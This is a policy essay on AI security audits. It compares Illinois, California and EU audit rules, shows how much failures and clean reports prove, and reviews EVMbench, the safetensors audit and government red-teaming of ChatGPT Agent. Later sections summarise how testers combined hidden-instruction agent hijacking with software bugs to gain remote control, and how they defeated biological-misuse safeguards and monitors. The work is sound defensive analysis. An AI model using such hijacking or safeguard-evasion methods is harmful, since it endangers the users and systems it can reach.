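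The legal protection developers would gain from being assessed shrank as the bill moved through the legislature. An early version would have given the developer of a certified model a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later one replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a claimant could try to rebut. In the enacted law, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. This change seems sensible, because companies would have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier if a certificate had protected them from liability.

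AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A code review unrelated to legal compliance would presumably not be covered.

Registration mostly requires disclosure. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors submit their certifications, a description of their services and their standard procedures, and pay a fee. They don't have to pass a test, and the state must announce that registration is not an endorsement. Once registered, a firm must assign people who together have the skills for the job.

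The rules on independence are more detailed than those in Illinois. Auditors may not assess systems they helped to design or run. Anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while employed by the company must wait 12 months before auditing it, and auditors may not negotiate for a job with the company during the audit. This would rule out the job offer in Bak-Coleman's hypothetical example, in which a company approaches an evaluator during the evaluation. Earlier versions of the bill also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards. The enacted law dropped that rule, so an auditor can accept a job there as soon as the audit ends.

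Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own long-established standards instead of the Act's rules on independence and report content, so a security firm and an accounting firm could do the same audit under different requirements. If the state finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy.

California requires the auditor to give the report to the audited company, but no one has to publish it or send it to the state. The report must describe the limits of the audit, including anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access. NCC Group voluntarily included this kind of information in its report on Google.

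| | White House Accord | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Six companies, by voluntary promise | Developers above the thresholds for computing power and revenue | Nobody under this law |
| What the auditor checks | Whether the company's controls work | Compliance with section 10, including the company's own framework | Controls needed to comply with state law |
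| Who can be an auditor | Not defined | A third party with demonstrated competence | Anyone who registers and can staff the audit competently |
| What independence requires | Not defined | No financial interest, no fee that depends on the result | No impairing interests, no review of one's own work, limits on job moves |
| Who receives the report | The board committee | The company, then the state and the public in redacted form | The company |

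### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU combines binding duties with a voluntary code. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate those models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The Act does not require these providers to have a yearly outside audit.

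The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives providers one way to show that they meet these duties. Each signatory sets a security goal that specifies which attackers it intends to keep out, then chooses measures to meet that goal. The Code lists independent security reviews among its checks, along with simulated attacks and bug bounties. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same objectives.

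An outside security review is therefore not a separate legal duty. A provider that does not sign the Code must still keep its models and infrastructure secure, and must show the Commission's AI Office by some other means that they are. A signatory that skips an outside review has not necessarily broken the AI Act, because the Act requires adequate security, but it has less evidence that its security was adequate.

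The Code sets a firmer requirement for outside evaluations of the models themselves. Signatories should arrange them unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The exception for a failed search is realistic, but it means that a shortage of evaluators can exempt a provider from the requirement.

### What one developer would owe

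Revenue alone does not determine which audits a company needs. Suppose a company called Alder earns $600 million a year, has customers in Illinois, California and the EU, and trained its main model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. It has signed the EU's Code but not the White House Accord.

| Date | What Alder owes |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | EU: evaluations, incident reports and adequate security under the AI Act; outside model evaluations under the Code unless an exception applies; outside security reviews if its chosen measures include them |
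| January 1, 2027 | Illinois: a disclosure statement and a fee, but no audit |
| January 1, 2028 | Illinois: a published framework and the first yearly audit |
| Within 30 days of receiving each audit report | Illinois: publication of a summary and the redacted report, with a copy to the state |
| January 1, 2029 | California: still no audit, but any auditor it hires to check compliance with state law must be registered |

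Alder must also publish a safety framework under California's frontier AI law, and it could probably adapt the same document for Illinois.

The Illinois law's framework and audit requirements take effect on the same day, so an auditor hired on January 1, 2028 would have almost no record of compliance to examine. The audit clause sets no deadline for the report. Alder's first informative report might therefore appear in late 2028 or early 2029, more than two years after Pritzker signed the law.

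If Alder's revenue first passed $500 million in 2028, it would meet the Illinois definition on January 1, 2029, and its audit duty would begin on April 1. If Alder instead trained a smaller model, using 8 × 10²⁵ operations, Illinois would not require an audit even if Alder had $600 million in revenue, though the EU's duties would still apply. Illinois also counts later training, so using another 3 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ and trigger the audit duty.

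A company could use one security assessment for more than one purpose. Alder could commission a penetration test of its weight storage, give the results to the Illinois auditor as evidence about its controls, and use them to support its security claims to the AI Office. SB 813 also directs California's agency to accept existing audits that meet its requirements, where practicable. Alder would still need the Illinois audit, because the auditor has to give an opinion on compliance with that state's law.

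### Whether mandatory audits create accountability

Supporters of the Illinois law say it replaces trust with evidence. In Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks*, Steve Wimmer of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, calls the alternative "blind trust". The coalition's chief executive made a similar case for California's registry, telling legislators that businesses would not work without audited financial statements, according to Citizen Portal. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, supported both California bills as a framework for safety and accountability.

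The claim is strongest where the law leaves the company no choice. Google could have kept NCC Group's report private, and OpenAI could decline to repeat its pilot with Transluce, but a large developer in Illinois will have to hire an auditor every year and publish at least part of every report. Readers can then see whether a problem persists from one year to the next, much as NCC Group noticed that some of the first Kubernetes findings remained open. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company takes a legal risk if its summary is much more favorable than the report.

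The comparison with financial statements is less convincing. Financial auditors check accounts against detailed rules that apply to every company, whereas an auditor in Illinois largely checks a developer against a document the developer wrote. Suppose Alder's framework promises that managers will review access to the model weights every quarter. The auditor can confirm that four reviews took place and report substantial compliance, even though an overly broad Kubernetes permission might let any experimental job read the weights. Only testing would reveal that problem.

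Audits may well reward paperwork, because a company that makes precise promises gives its auditor more chances to find a deviation than one that makes vague promises. The Act reduces this problem a little, since the framework is public and the auditor must assess the internal controls in detail. A conscientious auditor could conclude that a detailed assessment requires a penetration test, but a cheaper competitor could conclude that interviews and records are enough, and the developer chooses which one to hire. Illinois could fix much of this by requiring each audit to include a technical test of how the developer protects its model weights.

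The supply of auditors is also a problem, mainly because the necessary skills are spread across different organisations. METR and Apollo understand frontier models, security firms know how to break into infrastructure, and accounting firms are used to formal auditing standards. Desai similarly writes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. The number of auditors matters less, because few companies will meet the Illinois thresholds, at least at first. Illinois lets a firm contract for expertise it lacks, so firms will probably form joint teams. These could work well, as Trail of Bits and Atredis did on Kubernetes, but an accounting firm could also add one AI specialist and claim to qualify.

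The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405 as premature. Its representative argued that a registry without clear standards would produce audits of questionable quality and "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The enacted law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which suggests that some do not exist yet. It helps that the registry opens a year after the criteria for verification organisations are due. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, so it has an interest in delay. The audit firm BABL AI, whose chief executive testified for the bill, has the opposite interest, because the registry could bring it customers and some official standing.

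Mandatory audits could favour large firms, but the Illinois law guards against this by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their least demanding kind of audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, which would be 0.05 to 0.1 per cent of Alder's revenue. That could still matter to a developer that is losing money, and staff time would add to the cost. Smaller developers may also face indirect pressure if customers start to demand the same kind of report from everyone. Desai warns that an assurance process too expensive for smaller firms would leave gaps across the market.

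Registration fees could burden small audit firms more than large ones. California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports an official estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running the scheme as drafted in July 2025. The enacted law lets the state set these fees high enough to cover its reasonable costs. If the estimate still held and 50 firms registered, recovering the full cost would require $100,000 to $200,000 a year from each. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but the fee could keep out a specialist firm with ten employees. The state may charge less, and it should probably scale the fee to firm size, because small specialists have done some of the most useful work on AI infrastructure.

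## What a reported failure and a clean report each prove

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to publish at least part of an audit report every year. Some auditors will report failures and others will find little wrong, and these results differ in how much they prove. For example, the claim that no employee can read users' prompts covers every employee and every method, so one employee who reads one prompt refutes it. If a hundred assessors try to read a prompt and fail, the claim is still unproven, and how much more credible it becomes depends on how likely they were to succeed if a way existed.

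### What a failure refutes

A failure refutes a claim for the version tested, under the conditions the claim states. Intel and AMD could accept every Battering RAM result and still deny breaking their security promises, which had already excluded physical attacks. A failure is also weak evidence of how a product compares with its rivals. A library with ten published flaws may well be safer than one that nobody has audited.

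The reported failure also has to be real. Assessors sometimes report flaws that don't exist, and where real flaws are rare, false alarms can outnumber correct reports. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 systems have a certain flaw. Assessors find it in 80 of them, but also wrongly report it in 90 (10 per cent) of the 900 systems without it. More than half of their 170 reports would be wrong.

Reproduction solves most of this problem. When assessors publish a failure in enough detail for others to reproduce it, anyone with the skill can check whether it is a false alarm, and the assessors' reputation and motives no longer matter much.

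### The chance that remains after a null result

For a null result, two numbers matter. Call p the chance, before the audit, that the system has a flaw of the kind in question. Call d the chance that the assessors find such a flaw if it is there. If they never raise false alarms, the chance that the system has the flaw after they report none is:

p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

If half of 100 systems are flawed (p = 0.5) and assessors find 80 per cent of the flaws (d = 0.8), they catch 40 of the 50 flawed systems and miss 10. Those 10 and the 50 sound systems all get clean reports, so 10 of the 60 clean reports, or 17 per cent, are wrong. With d = 0.3, assessors miss 35 flawed systems, and 35 of the 85 clean reports, or 41 per cent, are wrong. A clean report from the weaker audit therefore lowers a reader's estimate of the chance of a flaw only from 50 to 41 per cent.

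Occasional false alarms hardly change these results. If the assessors wrongly reported a flaw in 10 per cent of sound systems, the 17 per cent would rise to 18. The starting value p matters much more. With d = 0.8, a clean report lowers a p of 10 per cent to 2 per cent, and a p of 90 per cent to 64 per cent. Nobody has measured p for a service like Google's Private AI Compute, so the formula is better for comparing audits than for estimating the probability that a particular system has a flaw.

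A clean report does not help show that a system has no flaws of any kind. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that modern software in use always contains more vulnerabilities to find. He relies on Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and on Rice's theorem, which extends this to every non-trivial question about what programs do. If Spring is right, p is 1 for "this system has some flaw", and the formula then gives 1 for any d below 1, so no clean report could change a reader's mind.

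Spring concludes more than the theorems prove. They rule out a method that works for every program, but one small program may still have no flaws left, and someone may be able to prove a particular property of it. Spring accepts that specialised tools can prove specific properties in specific types of systems. Assessors should tie a null result to a narrow claim, such as "opening this file cannot run code", for which p may start well below 1.

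### Reports that the client keeps private

These calculations assume that readers would have seen the report whatever the assessors found. Suppose a firm can commission three independent audits, each with d = 0.8, and show only a clean one. If the system has the flaw, all three teams will find it with probability 0.8³, or about 51 per cent, so the firm will have a clean report to show the other 49 per cent of the time. If the system has no flaw, the firm will always have one. Starting from p = 0.5, the chance that the system has the flaw despite the clean report is 0.488 ÷ 1.488, or 33 per cent. A reader who believed this was the only audit would put it at 17 per cent.

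The table gives the chance that a flaw remains, starting from p = 0.5.

| Chance of detection (d) | One audit, published whatever the result | Three audits, one clean report shown | Three audits, all published, all clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41% | 49% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 47% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 33% | 1% |

In each of the last two columns, the firm pays for three audits. With good auditors, a reader who sees all three clean reports can be nearly certain that the flaw is absent. A reader who sees only one selected report learns less than they would from a single audit with guaranteed publication.

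In the example, a cynical firm leaves the flaw unfixed and looks for another auditor. A firm that fixes what the first team found and then asks a second team to check has behaved well, though it should publish both reports. Outsiders usually can't tell the two firms apart.

A commitment made in advance removes most of the doubt. The Kubernetes group promised to publish before it chose an auditor. A private company could announce each audit on the day work starts, naming the assessor and the scope, so that everyone would notice if the report never appeared. Assessors could insist on this in their contracts. Bounties have a related problem. An unclaimed reward at Apple is a null result with an unknown d, because Apple doesn't publish how many people tried.

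### What two teams can tell readers about the flaws both missed

When two teams examine the same system and publish everything, readers can estimate how much both of them missed. Suppose Team A finds 20 flaws and Team B finds 15, with 10 on both lists. Team B found half of Team A's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws there are, its 15 are half of a total of 30:

total ≈ (A's flaws × B's flaws) ÷ shared flaws = (20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

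The teams know of 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain undiscovered. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to Petersen, who devised it in 1896 to count fish migrating into a Danish fjord, and to Lincoln, who used it for waterfowl in 1930. Webster and Kemp calculate that widely used versions of the estimate are often too small.

The capture-recapture method assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Security flaws violate these assumptions more than fish do. Suppose a system has 20 easy flaws and 40 hard ones, and each of two teams finds 16 of the easy ones and two of the hard ones. The teams would share about 13 findings, nearly all of them easy flaws. The formula would then give a total of about 25 flaws, of which the teams know 23, so a reader would conclude that two remain when there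 are actually 37. If the teams divide the code between them, they share few findings and the estimate becomes far too high.

The teams must also agree on when two findings are the same flaw. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists the counts the method needs: defects found by only the first inspector, by only the second, and by both. For WhatsApp's Private Processing, NCC Group reported 21 findings and Trail of Bits reported 28, but readers have no list of which ones match. The formula gives a total of 42 flaws if the firms shared 14, and 84 if they shared seven. Two experts could easily differ that much over which findings to match, since one firm may report as a single flaw what the other splits into three.

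Finally, the code has to stay the same while both teams work. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) warns that an estimate for static code may have little value if developers introduce new flaws faster than they remove old ones. Meta was repairing Private Processing in the same months the two firms were examining it.

Because of these weaknesses, the estimate is more useful as a warning than as reassurance. If two competent teams cover the same ground and share few findings, many flaws probably remain, but a large overlap may only mean that both teams found the easy flaws.

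### Measuring the chance of detection

Readers need d to interpret a null result, but auditors almost never report it. An owner can estimate it by planting flaws and counting how many the assessors find, as *Vulnerability Forecasting* describes. If they find seven out of ten, the best estimate of d is 0.7, but with such a small sample the result is compatible with anything from about 0.35 to 0.93. Starting from p = 0.5, a null result would then leave a 7 to 39 per cent chance that a flaw exists. The planted flaws also have to resemble real ones, and the owner has to remove them all afterwards.

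Fuzzing, a form of automated testing, produces more data by feeding a program huge numbers of random or malformed inputs and checking for failures. *STADS* (2018) treats this like ecology, where researchers use the species they have recorded to estimate how many they have yet to see. As a rule of thumb, if n independent random inputs cause no failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n. After a million clean inputs, that limit is about three in a million.

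*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) applies similar reasoning to bugs that ordinary users run into. It estimates the share of future bug encounters that will involve bugs nobody has yet seen, by dividing the number of bugs seen exactly once by the total number of bug encounters. In simulations with 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3 per cent, slightly above the true share of 27.7 per cent. The paper relied on simulations because real bug archives don't record how many users ran into each bug.

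These methods suit reliability better than security. They rely on future inputs resembling past ones, but an attacker will search for the one input in a trillion that causes a failure and then use it every time.

### Errors in EVMbench

AI agents now do part of the work in some audits, so their detection rates matter too. On February 18, 2026, OpenAI and the crypto investment firm Paradigm released EVMbench, which tests whether agents can detect, patch and exploit flaws in smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that often hold money. The benchmark contains 120 vulnerabilities from 40 audits, most of which were open competitions, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source benchmark EVMbench tests how well AI agents handle smart contract exploits*. Smart contracts are not AI infrastructure, but EVMbench is an attempt to measure a detection rate, which audit reports lack.

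The best agents in the original tests detected 45.6 per cent of the vulnerabilities, according to Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026). Nethermind, a vendor, claims in *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026) that its own tool detected 67 per cent and Claude Opus 47 per cent. If p = 0.5 and d is the detection rate, the chance that a vulnerability is present after a null result would be 35 per cent for the best original agent and 25 per cent for Nethermind's tool.

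But the benchmark has errors. OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits smart contracts, reviewed part of the list and found that four vulnerabilities listed as "high severity" cannot be exploited. In one, an attacker supposedly collects two refunds by cancelling the same order twice, but the first cancellation erases the record of who placed the order, so the contract rejects the second. Another depends on a subtraction wrapping around from below zero to an enormous number, which the contract's version of the programming language prevents. Agents would lose marks for correctly ignoring these supposed flaws and gain marks for reporting them.

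OpenZeppelin considers four errors enough to reorder a leaderboard, which is true when scores are close. Suppose a tool matched 54 of the 120 entries, a score of 45 per cent. Without the four invalid entries, its score would be 43 per cent if it had matched all four and 47 per cent if it had matched none. Removing them would not close a gap of 20 points, like the one Nethermind reports. However, OpenZeppelin's researchers checked only audits dated after August 2025, so the full list may contain more errors.

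Most of the vulnerabilities in EVMbench came from audit reports published in 2024 and 2025, which the models may have read in training. If an agent remembers a vulnerability from a report, its score overstates how well it would do on new code. Peng and colleagues therefore built a separate set of 22 real incidents that happened after the release of every model they tested. They also expanded the comparison from 14 combinations of model and software to 26. The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* reports their view that EVMbench's results may have been too favorable to automated auditing.

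The list is also biased in a way that better checking wouldn't remove, because every entry is a flaw that somebody had already found. The flaws that matter after a null result are the ones everybody missed, and those are probably harder to find.

OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in how people judge such benchmarks. That interest matters little for the four errors, because anyone with the code can check them, for example by trying to cancel an order twice. OpenZeppelin proposes that benchmark builders use recent or undisclosed flaws, require a working demonstration of each one, set up a dispute process and have experts check the list before release.

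### The safetensors audit

Trail of Bits' 2023 audit of safetensors found flaws, led to repairs and produced a null result, and each of these deserves a different degree of confidence.

The main adverse finding is easy to reproduce. The flaw let people build a file that was valid in two formats at once, and Dahlgren and colleagues made their own report such a file. It opens as a PDF and also unzips into four examples of the attack. Their appendices contain the code for their tests, so readers can rerun those too.

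Hugging Face resolved nine of the ten findings, and the library now refuses a file with extra data at the end. The exception was a minor finding about empty arrays. The developers banned these arrays, discovered that PyTorch and other libraries produce them, and lifted the ban.

"Resolved" covers repairs of very different strength. For two of the findings, the developers only improved the documentation. The flaw in the tool that converts PyTorch files also counts as resolved, but the developers addressed it with a warning and a confirmation message, so a user who ignored the warning could still run a stranger's code.

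Later events suggest that converting old files deserved more attention. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that the security startup HiddenLayer later studied Hugging Face's conversion service and demonstrated an attack with a malicious PyTorch model. The auditors had also recommended weights_only, a safer PyTorch loading option, as a long-term fix. Promptfoo, which makes a scanner for model files, lists a critical flaw from 2025 that bypasses this option.

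The assessors found no way to execute arbitrary code through the core library, which is fairly strong evidence that none exists. The library is small, its Rust core contains none of the "unsafe" code where memory errors usually occur, and the assessors could read everything. But they had only two person-weeks, and they rated the library's arithmetic and data handling as weak. The library's own tests ran more than 87 per cent of its lines but rarely used hostile input.

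EleutherAI called safetensors safe in the headline of its announcement, but acknowledged in the text that nobody can prove the absence of flaws. It also wrote that all the companies had agreed to publish the full report, but didn't say whether they agreed before they saw the findings. As the table above shows, that timing affects how much a clean result proves.

### The ChatGPT Agent tests

In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body within NIST, tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the test. CAISI's team found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, the team combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in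 material the agent reads.

The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session, and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* attributes the first judgement to OpenAI's engineers, but the OpenAI text it was summarising attributes it to CAISI. OpenAI's version is therefore safer to follow.

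Calling a flaw "unexploitable" means that nobody has yet found a way to exploit it, so like any null result, it depends on the assessors' skill and time. If CAISI had stopped after its first analysis, it might have reported two bugs as harmless. Auditors who lower a flaw's rating because they found no way to exploit it, as NCC Group did with WhatsApp's year-long certificates, should say how long they looked.

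Tests that cover one kind of attack at a time can miss attacks that combine several. VentureBeat reports that ChatGPT Agent scored 95 per cent in OpenAI's published tests against one type of malicious instruction on web pages. That score may be accurate without showing how well the agent would resist an attack that combines a hidden instruction with two software bugs.

If an attack succeeds 50 per cent of the time, one failed attempt after a repair proves little, because the unrepaired system would also have resisted half the attempts. Seven failures in a row are stronger evidence, since they would happen less than 1 per cent of the time if the repair had changed nothing. OpenAI doesn't mention a retest by CAISI.

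Outsiders have to take the finding largely on trust. OpenAI does not give the steps or the number of attempts, and five successes in ten tries would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19 to 81 per cent. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms the work but refers readers to the companies' posts for the results. The finding is still credible, because a company has little reason to invent a serious flaw in its own product. A report of no flaws would deserve more suspicion if it reached the public only through the company.

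Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May to August of the same year. The institute had access that real attackers lack, including prototypes and the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, which probably raised its d considerably. It submitted more than a dozen vulnerability reports, and OpenAI strengthened its defences after each round. By the end, the testers could defeat the whole system only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings.

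That rising effort is better evidence than a bare statement that the testers found nothing in the last week. But OpenAI had switched off its account bans for the tests, so this work did not test its conclusion that monitoring would catch a real attacker. That conclusion is a reasonable forecast based on the number of warnings.

### What each kind of report should contain

A useful failure report contains:

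- the claim or requirement that failed, in the owner's own words
- the exact version and configuration, and the route by which the tester reached the system
- what the attacker needed at the start, such as a stolen password or physical access
- the steps, with any files or code, and the number of attempts and successes
- what the attacker gained, and what stayed protected
- other products that may have the same flaw, and who knows about it already
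- the state of the repair and the date and method of any retest

Many official forms don't ask for enough of this information. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, with forms ranging from seven fields to 53. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version and how the reporter accessed it (through a website, an API or another company's product), but most forms ask only for the model's name. Only two ask whether the reporter has made the flaw public or soon will, which developers need to know to decide what to fix first.

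A useful null report needs more explanation, since readers have no demonstration to repeat:

- the kind of flaw the assessors looked for and the claim it would have refuted
- the version, the configuration and everything outside the scope
- the time and skills that went into each component
- the attacks that the assessors tried, including those that came close
- access that they requested and did not get, and anything that the client removed from the report
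- evidence about d, such as planted flaws or a second team's results
- who chose the assessors, who could have stopped publication, and what other audits the client has commissioned
- changes to the system that would make the result out of date

An assessor could fit the core of this into a few sentences. In an invented example:

> Three assessors spent 30 days looking for ways to read stored model weights from an ordinary research account. They found none in version 4.2, but they did find six of the eight flaws the owner had planted for the test. Before work began, the owner agreed to publish the result. The owner has commissioned no other audit of this system since 2025.

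Dahlgren and colleagues meet most of these conditions. They name the exact version of the code and describe their methods, but they offer no evidence about d and don't break down their time by component. The public account of CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent would not meet the first list's requirements for version, steps and attempts.

### Publication and the risk of helping attackers

The most common objection to publishing adverse findings is that attackers read them too. The usual answer is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. The finder can also publish in stages, warning and advising users at once but withholding the technical steps until most users have installed the repair. A retest before the steps are released confirms that they no longer work.

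In July 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that it had told another company about a previously unknown flaw in that company's software and was working with it on a patch. Publishing full details at that point would have endangered everyone else who ran the software. But those other customers also had a reason to want to know about the flaw, because until they did, they couldn't tighten their controls as OpenAI could while waiting for the patch.

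The harm from delaying disclosure grows every week, so whoever finds a flaw should set a deadline for publishing it at the start, as Google's Project Zero does. Waiting achieves little when no repair is possible. For example, no update can change the memory encryption in Intel's existing server chips, but customers who learn of an attack on it can at least move their most sensitive work elsewhere.

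Coordinated disclosure works worst when one flaw affects many companies, and some attacks on language models work against several developers' products. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share flaw reports with competitors, so a researcher who tells one company may leave the others exposed. To warn them all, the researcher has to fill in a different form for each. Eight of the 12 systems in the survey coordinate with other organisations, but many AI researchers don't know that such channels exist.

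Longpre and colleagues built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, that turns one submission into a standard report and can send it to many developers and coordinators. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but have not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs. The tool does not oblige a company that receives a report to act or publish.

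Researchers also face legal risk. Longpre and colleagues call protection for good-faith research essential and note that even keeping the evidence may be a crime in some cases, such as when a model produces sexual images of children. Few of the systems they studied tell reporters what to do in such cases. A finder who fears prosecution may not report the flaw at all, and then a disclosure schedule doesn't help.

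The other objection is that publishing audits puts candid firms at a disadvantage. If a company publishes ten findings, journalists can put the number in a headline and competitors can use it in sales pitches, while a company that hides its audits looks clean. This is partly true. For example, heise online counted 49 vulnerabilities in WhatsApp's service, a number that would have been much lower if Meta had hired only one auditor.

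Retests reduce the penalty for disclosing flaws, because the company can publish each flaw together with proof of its repair. Buyers can help by asking every supplier for its latest audit and treating a refusal as a bad sign. A list of small, repaired flaws is evidence that the auditors looked carefully, which makes the absence of a large one more convincing. Few buyers read audits that closely, though, so a company that discloses its flaws will probably still be at some disadvantage unless its competitors have to publish as well.

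A shared public record would spread that burden. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises comments to the US standards agency. Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network are among the commenters asking for a database of AI vulnerabilities modelled on the CVE system. Buyers could then look up every supplier in the same place. Someone other than the suppliers would need to decide what goes in, since a supplier can refuse to list a flaw, as Intel did with Battering RAM and WireTap.
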